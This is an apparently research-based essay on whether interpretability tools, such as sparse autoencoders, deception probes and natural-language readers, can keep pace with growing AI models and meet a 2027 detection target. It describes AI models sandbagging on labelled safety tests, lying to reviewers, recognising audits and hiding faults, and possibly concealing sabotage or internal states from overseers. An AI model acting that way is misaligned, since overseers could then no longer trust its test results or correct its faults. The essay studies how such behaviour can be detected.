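A copy might have another advantage besides size, which is that it already uses the same internal code. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They trained several models to describe its features and activations, and scored the descriptions out of 100:

| Model trained to describe Llama-3.1-8B | Unseen SAE features | Whole activations |
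|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after matching up the two models' activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The two columns use different scores, so only comparisons within a column make sense. The copy did far better than a model almost nine times its size, especially on whole activations, which none of the models had trained on. But the previous version did just as well as the copy, and the large model improved a lot once the researchers gave it a rough translation between the two sets of activations. Performance seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are, and those of a closely related model are similar enough.

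It is less clear that models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage when they studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They trained a model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect it, and a second model trained on the same data predicted those effects just as well.

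A copy of a faulty model might inherit the fault, including any motive to hide it, so developers would rather use a reader they have other reasons to trust. If a close relative of the model is enough, they could build the reader from an earlier version they have studied for longer. They could also test for inherited faults by planting a fault in a model and comparing a reader made from the faulty model with one made from the clean original. If the reader made from the faulty model reports the fault less often, or if readers of either kind find fewer planted faults in each larger model, then building readers from copies isn't enough to keep pace.

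### Training a reader on experiments

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was founded on the idea that specialised oversight agents can keep pace with AI capabilities if they train on vast amounts of data (Schwettmann, 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) explains how to produce that data.

The plan is for an AI assistant to write about 100,000 short programs based on experiments in published machine learning papers. Each program would run an experiment on one "subject model". Some would only prompt the subject model, while others would read its activations, steer it or fine-tune it. Running each program on about 10,000 inputs would produce a billion records containing about a trillion tokens of text. The oversight model would learn from this text by predicting what comes next, as an ordinary language model does with text from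 the internet.

One of the example programs looks for sandbagging. It generates 20 tasks from a description of a type of task. The subject model does each task twice, once labelled as a safety test and once unlabelled. A judge scores the answers from 0 to 10, and the program prints whether the unlabelled answers were better by more than 1.5 points. Only then does it print the task description.

This order is clever because, to predict the description, the oversight model has to work backwards from the result to the kind of task that would produce it. An auditor could later start with the result "the model sandbagged" and ask for tasks likely to produce it. The auditor needn't trust the answer, because they can check it by running the program.

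Steinhardt points out that this training data can never be wrong, since the results come from running the code. The data is right about what a program prints, but the program may not measure what its author intended. A model that recognises tests without a label, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently can, might sandbag equally with or without one, and the program would report no gap.

The plan also produces an oversight model that is specific to one subject model. Developers can reuse the programs for the next subject model, but they have to run them again. If the sandbagging program is typical, a billion runs would require 40 billion answers from the new model. The plan would take much less work to repeat if an oversight model trained on one subject model needed only a little extra data to interpret its successor.

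Transluce has predicted what should happen at each scale. With about 10,000 records of a single kind of experiment, an oversight model with 1 to 8 billion parameters should improve steadily on easy tasks and start to succeed at some harder ones. With about 100 kinds of experiment, training on all of them should improve performance on each. At about a million records, a model without any specialised training should beat several simple methods, and at 10 million it should beat the specialised models from the first stage. If training on many kinds of experiment doesn't improve performance on each one, that would count against the central idea.

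In a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) reported training assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and measuring scaling laws for hard tasks such as behaviour elicitation, which means finding prompts that bring out a given behaviour. These laws describe how fast the reader improves with more computing power. To know whether it keeps pace, one also needs to measure how much harder the same questions become as the subject model grows. If their difficulty grows faster than the reader's ability, the reader falls behind even as it improves.

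### A short list that carries over

Developers wouldn't need to read most of a model if the dangerous concepts were few, common and similar from one model to the next. They could keep a list of perhaps 50 concepts, such as deceiving an overseer or recognising a test, and find those in each new model. The work would stay about the same however many features the model had.

Readings keep pace with common concepts better than with features in general. If features again follow the $1/k$ law, a model has a billion of them, and researchers have found the 30 million most common, then coverage is 3% by kind and 84% by occurrence. If the number of features triples each year and the number of readings doubles, coverage by kind falls to 2% and then 1.3%, while coverage by occurrence falls only to about 83% and then 82%. A concept that is common enough to be covered today stays covered as long as it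 doesn't move down the ranking faster than the tools do.

The list also has to carry over. Two models trained on similar text probably learn many of the same concepts, but each has its own arrangement of numbers, so a probe from one model is usually meaningless in the other. One remedy is to run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a linear map $M$ and an offset $b$ that turn the new model's activations into an approximation of the old model's. The old probe $w_{\text{old}}$ then scores the new model like this:

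$$\text{score} = w_{\text{old}} \cdot (M h_{\text{new}} + b)$$

Fitting the map requires no examples of deception, which makes the method attractive for faults that are hard to find examples of.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes moving probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, both very small by current standards. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but failed on computer code and on identifying languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features fixed both failures, so the features themselves had carried over.

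Later results are also mostly encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes still work on a model after it has been trained on another model's outputs, even though its activations have rotated. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) covers six models from four families and transfers the probes using only neutral, unlabelled text. The simplest probes, which rely on the difference between two averages, transferred best. But matching the models' activations more closely didn't reliably make the probes work better, so developers can't assume that a probe will transfer just because two models look similar.

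*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on a Qwen model also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two models from other developers. A probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, though a perfect score is more often a sign of an easy test than of a perfect detector. When the researchers controlled for answer length, the results across model families were mixed, so the probe may have relied partly on length.

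Even a probe that transfers well needs a new alarm threshold. It can rank lies above honest answers in the new model and still flag everything, or nothing, at the old threshold. Bauer and colleagues found this problem in an oracle whose yes-or-no answers about flattery were right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered no. Ranking cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards yes still put a flattering case above a harmless one 83% of the time.

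Developers can reset a probe's threshold using ordinary conversations. Nearly all of these are harmless, so the share that the probe flags is close to its false-alarm rate. To measure the new detection rate, developers need faults in the new model, and in practice they have to plant some. If a transferred probe with a fresh threshold catches far fewer planted faults than a probe trained from scratch, the concept hasn't carried over to the new model.

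The list could also be too short. Developers who investigate a serious incident can check whether any listed concept was active at the time. Occasional gaps are to be expected, but if developers have to add a new concept after most investigations, there are more than a few dangerous concepts.

### Are larger models harder to read?

Readings can more easily keep pace with larger models if the parts of a large model are as legible as those of a small one. Cammarata says they are, both in a vision network trained at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and in language models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, reading a larger model takes more work but no new methods.

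*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of a related trend. The researchers studied a training method in which reviewers choose the better of two answers and the model learns to produce what reviewers prefer. Cheap reviewers sometimes prefer a convincing lie, so the researchers ran a probe on every answer and sent the suspicious ones to a more reliable and more expensive reviewer.

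Hollinsworth and colleagues set the probe to flag 99% of the lies in the training data and counted how often the trained model gave deceptive answers that the probe missed. For the Llama family, the rate fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar trend. They think larger models represent honest and deceptive answers more distinctly, so a probe can separate them more easily. The rate could instead have risen with size, since larger models might have been better at exploiting the reviewers' weaknesses.

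This more than keeps pace if the standard is constant coverage, but it may not if the standard is constant risk. The share of lies that went undetected fell from 34% to 14% over a 405-fold increase in model size, or by about 29% for each tenfold increase. If a tenfold larger model could do twice as much harm with each undetected lie, the risk would still rise by about 42% with each tenfold increase.

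The trend also depends on having the right training data. When set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same kind of lies it was tested on falsely flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Probes trained on other collections of lies falsely flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. New models take on new kinds of work, so developers may often have to rely on probes trained on other kinds of lies. The lies in the experiment were also easy to spot from the conversation alone, and the researchers say a monitor reading the text would have done better than the probes.

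A probe reads one property, so these results don't show whether a larger model's parts are as easy to label as a smaller one's. Researchers could test that on a family of models of different sizes, trained the same way. They would use the same agent to label a random sample of parts from each model, then check how well the labels predict activity on unfamiliar text. If accuracy drops steadily as the models grow, the parts are getting harder to label. If accuracy stays the same, larger models still have more parts to label. In the tests by inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

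## Reasons to doubt that coverage will track capability

Larger models may have more parts to label. Building larger dictionaries helps, but researchers have found that the gains shrink quickly as the dictionaries grow.

### What a larger dictionary buys

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million entries on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. They measured reconstruction error as 1 minus the variance explained. For a dictionary with $n$ entries, of which $k$ are active on each token, they fitted this law:

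$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

With 50 active entries it becomes much simpler:

$$\text{error} \approx 1.68\,n^{-0.181} + 0.19$$

The first term is a power law that shrinks by about 34% with each tenfold increase in dictionary size. The second term stays constant however large the dictionary gets.

| Entries in the dictionary | Error that shrinks | Constant error | Variance explained |
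|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 10 million | 0.09 | 0.19 | 72% |
| 100 million | 0.06 | 0.19 | 75% |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 77% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.19 | 81% |

The last three rows are extrapolations. Halving the part that shrinks takes about 46 times as many entries. Larger dictionaries also needed more text to finish training, roughly in proportion to $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. If the compute per token grows in proportion to $n$, training a dictionary 46 times as large takes about 550 times as much compute.

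The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects how well the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros.

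"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) compared dictionaries trained on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and for these models the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The result covers only one family of models and one kind of tool, but it suggests that coverage will be harder to maintain as models grow.

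Nobody knows where the constant comes from. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain something other than sparse features, in the extreme case plain noise, which would be harmless to miss. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the part of the error that couldn't be predicted linearly from the activation. As dictionaries grew, this part stayed about the same size in the middle layers studied. A new SAE trained on it did poorly and found less interpretable features, so this part of the error probably contains few ordinary features. But it also accounted for a share of the damage to the model's predictions in proportion to its size, which plain noise presumably wouldn't.

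Other methods might still reduce the approximation error. Allowing ten times as many active entries lowers the constant in the fitted law by only about 18%, and Gao and colleagues found that more active entries were harder to explain. Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error from the output of SAEs on earlier parts of the network. At the end of 2025, though, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still described the error as significant and showing "no signs of going away".

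### Curved families that absorb entries

Part of the problem may be that some concepts come in continuous families. A model can arrange a cyclic concept, such as the days of the week, around a circle in its activations. An SAE can reconstruct a circle exactly with four directions (right, left, up and down), but most points then need two active entries. If it uses only one entry at a time, its reconstruction of a point halfway between two of $n$ evenly spaced directions is off by $\sin(\pi/n)$ times the radius, which is 71% of the radius with 4 directions, 38% with 8 and 13% with 24. SAE training favours both low error and few active entries, so it can keep adding directions around the circle for a long time.

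The dictionary entries that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses for a curved family of features are unavailable for other concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as allocating entries where they most reduce the average error. Suppose a curved family is active on one token in 100, and one more entry would reduce its error on those tokens by 0.0001. That entry would reduce the average error by one in a million. Using the entry to perfectly reconstruct a concept found once in 10 million tokens, taking its error from 1 to 0, would reduce the average by only a tenth as much, so training would give the entry to the curved family.

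In one simulation, the most common feature was a curved family and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features, because nearly all its other entries were used for the curved family.

Whether this happens depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the feature of rank $i$ fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the error on a family with $n$ entries fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found keeps growing in proportion to the number of entries $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, then

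$$\text{features found} \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a tenfold larger dictionary finds only five times as many features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real SAEs are in. They suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly activation frequencies fall off in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and by their definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$. That would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. The frequencies of entries may differ from those of the model's features anyway, especially if some entries are tiling curves.

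The best evidence against a serious problem concerns $\beta$. The families that took up thousands of entries were artificial hollow spheres, on which every point was equally strong. When the researchers also let the strength vary, which is more realistic, adding entries stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. The Gemma Scope SAEs they examined also had few entries pointing in nearly the same direction, whereas an SAE tiling a curve should have many.

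Curvature could still explain the error that remains. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that larger dictionaries helped less in layers whose activations were more curved. Curvature and the number of dimensions tend to rise together in real models, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each separately.

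The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew. This makes geometric sense, since halving the spacing of entries along a line takes twice as many entries, but halving it in every direction of a ten-dimensional surface takes 1,024 times as many. Curvature mostly determined the error left at the largest size, which also makes sense, since a flat approximation to a curved surface is always slightly off, and more so where the surface bends more sharply. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

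Zaher and colleagues found the largest reconstruction errors in the middle layers of the 9-billion-parameter model. In the audit for a hidden reward-model motive, researchers had the most success reading a layer just before the middle, so the layers that SAEs reconstruct worst may be among the most useful to read. The "wall" is an obstacle for SAEs but may not be one for other tools. Zaher and colleagues could estimate the constant at only six layers, and they don't know whether it would persist in a dictionary of unlimited size.

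### Rare concepts stay out

Suppose that curves absorb no entries at all, and that features again follow the $1/k$ law. A dictionary of the 30 million commonest features out of a billion covers 84% of occurrences. One ten times as large covers

$$\frac{\ln(3 \times 10^8) + 0.577}{\ln(10^9) + 0.577} = \frac{20.10}{21.30} \approx 94\%$$

Coverage by kind rises from 3% to 30%, which still leaves out 700 million features. If 100 features are active on each token, each of these missing features appears at most about once in 64 million tokens, but together they make up five or six of the 100 features on an average token. An auditor would therefore encounter missing features on almost every token, but could read for months without encountering a particular one.

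A feature also has to appear many times in the training data for an SAE to learn it. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which the 300-millionth most common feature would appear about 600 times and the rarest of the billion features about 190 times. Nobody has shown how many appearances are enough.

Some entries never turn into features. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million entries in an earlier Anthropic SAE were "alive", meaning active at least once in 10 million tokens. If Amodei's count of 30 million features comes from this dictionary, the true number could be less than half that. Some of the dead entries may have stood for real features that appear less than once in 10 million tokens. Better training methods help, and only 7% of the entries in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE were dead.

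Training an SAE on transcripts of AI agents could add some of the missing concepts, but developers would have to suspect a concept before choosing text that contains it, much as they must before training a probe to detect it.

### Tools tested on last year's models

Much of the evidence about interpretability tools comes from models that were no longer at the frontier. Research on SAE scaling is a good example:

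| Study | Date | Language model studied | Age of that model | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-4 | 15 months | GPT-4o |
| Michaud and colleagues | September 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | 14 months | GPT-5 |
| Zaher and colleagues | May 2026 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Almost 2 years | Claude Mythos Preview |

The difference in size is at least as large. Transluce's largest oversight assistants have 1.1 trillion parameters, over 100 times as many as the larger Gemma model. The Llama model that AuditBench used was more than a year old when the benchmark appeared.

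Researchers outside the big companies can't get the weights of the leading closed models, and training 844 SAEs from scratch would be expensive even on a small model. Zaher and colleagues could do their study because Google had already released the models and the SAEs.

Laws found in old models can still hold for new ones. Zaher and colleagues found that error fell with dictionary size at nearly the same rate in Gemma 2 as in GPT-4, with exponents within about 0.03 of each other at the same relative depth. This is only one comparison, and the two studies used different kinds of SAE, but it is some evidence that results carry over between very different models. Nanda's team likewise reports that nothing broke when researchers scaled SAEs up to frontier models.

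Interpretability tools may be harder to adapt to new kinds of behaviour than to larger models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models working as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length. A tool that explains why a model completes a sentence as it does may be little help with a model that has spent six hours running code, reading its own notes and calling other programs, because the cause of a bad action might be spread over thousands of tokens and several documents.

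Companies can avoid most of the delay with their own models. Anthropic used internal readings to suppress test-awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the interpretability results that cheema discusses come from the system card published with Mythos 5.2. This in-house work is probably the best answer to the worry about delay, but it means that the publicly tested tools increasingly differ from those used on frontier models. Outsiders then have to rely on the company's account of how well its tools work. Apollo Research (2026) argues for giving external evaluators white-box access, since governments and third parties may otherwise struggle to make or check rigorous claims about the risk of losing control of AI.

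The delay could return in a different form if models began to learn continuously. A company might validate a probe in March and still be using it in June, after the model's weights had changed. The company would have to keep checking the probe for as long as it used the model.

### Concepts that nobody would recognise

A tool can find a feature without the auditor understanding what it represents. Most labels describe features in terms of things people already write about. That works for a model that learned mainly from human text, but reinforcement learning can teach a model any distinction that helps it earn reward, including ones nobody has needed a word for. A coding agent might learn to recognise the kind of test suite that will accept a wrong answer. People can understand this concept, but it takes a sentence to express, and an auditor skimming labels might see only "software testing".

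Automatic scoring doesn't reliably catch such labels. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" got a high score. If a text contains "stop" 10,000 times and the feature is active on 1,000 of those tokens and nowhere else, the explanation predicts every activation, but 90% of its predictions are wrong. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the features become more specific. They also concede that their own test for known features, based on 61 sets of labelled examples, depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

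Natural-language readers can describe an activation in a full sentence, which is an advantage over a short label, but that sentence can be fluent and wrong. A critical forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the reader may invent the thoughts people want to monitor. An auditor can often spot the mistake when the concept is familiar, but may have no other account to check the description against when it isn't.

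How soon this becomes a practical problem depends on how far models move beyond what people can follow. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, even if long transcripts made help from other models useful. He expected this to change as models came to do things "too complex for you to understand". Two years earlier he had thought the most likely route to catastrophe was heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that affect the world over long periods, such as running a company. In 2025 it still concerned him most, and he thought developers had barely begun such training. This training is also the most likely to produce concepts that don't appear in human writing.

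An auditor can sometimes use a feature that nobody has named. If the feature is active before every act of sabotage in a set of transcripts and rarely at other times, it can serve as an alarm. Researchers can also increase its activation and see what the model does. But both approaches need examples of the bad behaviour, or at least a good idea of what to test.

There is also some reason to expect the most important concepts to stay recognisable. Even a model that sabotaged a research project by a method no human would understand would have to track what its overseers know to hide the sabotage, and that involves ordinary ideas about people. A short list of concepts about deception could therefore remain useful long after auditors could no longer follow the technical details. The list would not help with a model that had learned a strange goal and did damage without seeing any reason to hide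 it.

### When the model recognises the audit

Developers can tell whether their tools are falling behind only if they can measure detection rates, and the best available way to do that is to plant faults in models. This assumes that a model with a real fault would behave in an audit much like a model with a planted one.

That assumption is getting weaker. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's report on the UK AI Security Institute's findings. This doesn't mean it concluded that often that it was in a test, or that it acted differently. Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model is stricter, since it counts awareness only when the readings linked it to a choice.

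To see what could go wrong, suppose that each audit conversation has a chance $d$ of exposing a fault, unless the model recognises the test and hides the fault, which happens in a share $a$ of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of finding the fault in $n$ of them is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-a)\,d\bigr)^n$$

Developers plant a fault that the model makes no effort to hide, so $a = 0$. If each conversation has a 10% chance of revealing it ($d = 10\%$), they find it 88% of the time with 20 conversations. With the same number of conversations, they would find a real fault 69% of the time if the model hid it in 43% of conversations, and only 8% of the time if the model hid it in 96% of them. In the 96% case, which is deliberately extreme, they would need about 525 conversations to reach 88%. The audit's measured detection rate would be 88% in every case, because it is measured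 on the planted fault.

Test-awareness does no harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this "evaluation invariance" and notes that Anthropic makes it a goal in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should act. The goal is sensible, but developers can't tell from ordinary tests whether they have reached it, because those tests measure only how the model behaves when tested.

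Researchers can use white-box tools to check how test-awareness affects a model's behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's test-awareness, measured misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction to subtract from the model's activations, and SAEs did no better than this simple method. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness, or lower, because changing a model's activations may itself cause some misbehaviour.

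Planted faults could help separate these possibilities. Developers could apply the same subtraction to a model they have good reason to consider harmless and see whether it starts to misbehave. They could also plant a fault that appears only when the model thinks nobody is testing it, then measure how often the audit finds it with and without the subtraction. That would bring the calibration closer to the case people worry about, but it would also rely on one internal method to judge the others.

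A highly capable model might also hide its internal states from its overseers. Hubinger gives the best reason not to assume that this will happen by default. He expects behavioural tests to become less informative as models improve, but sees no "similar fundamental reason" why reading their thoughts must get harder. A more capable model can be better at behaving well in a test, but it isn't clear that it can also be better at not thinking about the test.

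The readings so far are consistent with this. Anthropic's measure of consequential test-awareness was higher for Mythos 5.2 than for any of the earlier models that cheema lists, so the measure still detects some of it. But nobody knows how many cases the readings missed in any of these models, and a reason why detection needn't get harder is weaker than evidence that it won't.

### Progress in jumps

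Scaling laws describe what happens when researchers make the same tool bigger, but much of the field's progress has come from switching to a different tool, such as from SAEs to probes for known concepts, or to natural-language readers for hidden motives. In the audit for the reward-model motive, the SAEs had no entry for the idea that connected the model's odd behaviours, and it seems unlikely that ten times as many entries would have included one.

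More new tools are on the way, including Predictive Concept Decoders, presented in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. The post responds partly to Nanda's team and partly to Gao, who has defended the more ambitious aim of understanding networks from the bottom up. It argues that both sides are missing something.

So the curve for SAEs doesn't show that coverage must fall behind, but it would be a mistake to count on a jump arriving in time. New tools can bring new errors, such as invented descriptions, and developers have to measure the tools' detection rates from scratch. Some obstacles affect several kinds of tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one part off, so an important part can look unimportant. The same essay reports no sign that models designed to be interpretable from the start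 will become cheap enough to compete at the frontier.

The other main reply is that safety may require covering only a few dangerous concepts. This answers some of the doubts much better than others. If a dangerous concept is common and already known, the scaling law for SAEs hardly matters, because a probe can find the concept without an SAE. Delay also matters less, because developers can train a new probe quickly.

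However, a short list of concepts omits any that nobody thought to include, and it still needs honest calibration. So unfamiliar concepts and models that recognise tests seem to be stronger reasons for doubt than the slow improvement of SAEs, even though the evidence on SAEs is much more precise.

### How the 2027 target stands

Amodei's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As of early December 2026, the published evidence falls well short of that.

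The results fall short even on planted faults. The best white-box tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison succeeded less than half the time, and the natural-language reader found the hidden reward-model motive in at most 15% of audits. On the unplanted behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied, white-box tools gave no advantage. None of these studies establishes a false-alarm rate on harmless frontier models, which seems necessary to show that a tool works "reliably".

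Interpretability tools have also progressed. In April 2025, when Amodei set the target, no company had published an audit in which a tool described a frontier model's unwritten suspicions in sentences. By November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools reviewing every transcript in its automated behavioural audit. The tools have helped trace a bug to its source in the training data and expose an inflated test score. These individual cases don't show what share of all problems the tools would find.

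Nanda's team and Anthropic's have both lowered their aims. Anthropic's team wants its work to help safety within 6 to 18 months, which means between June 2027 and June 2028. The team might still get close to the target by concentrating on a few serious problems, but it would then be detecting the problems that developers had chosen to look for.

If "by 2027" means before the year begins, researchers have less than four weeks to meet Amodei's target and will almost certainly miss it. If it means the end of 2027, they have about 13 months. To detect even a bare majority of hidden motives like the planted one, they would have to more than triple the best published success rate, then show that the tools work as well on a current model that knows it is being audited.
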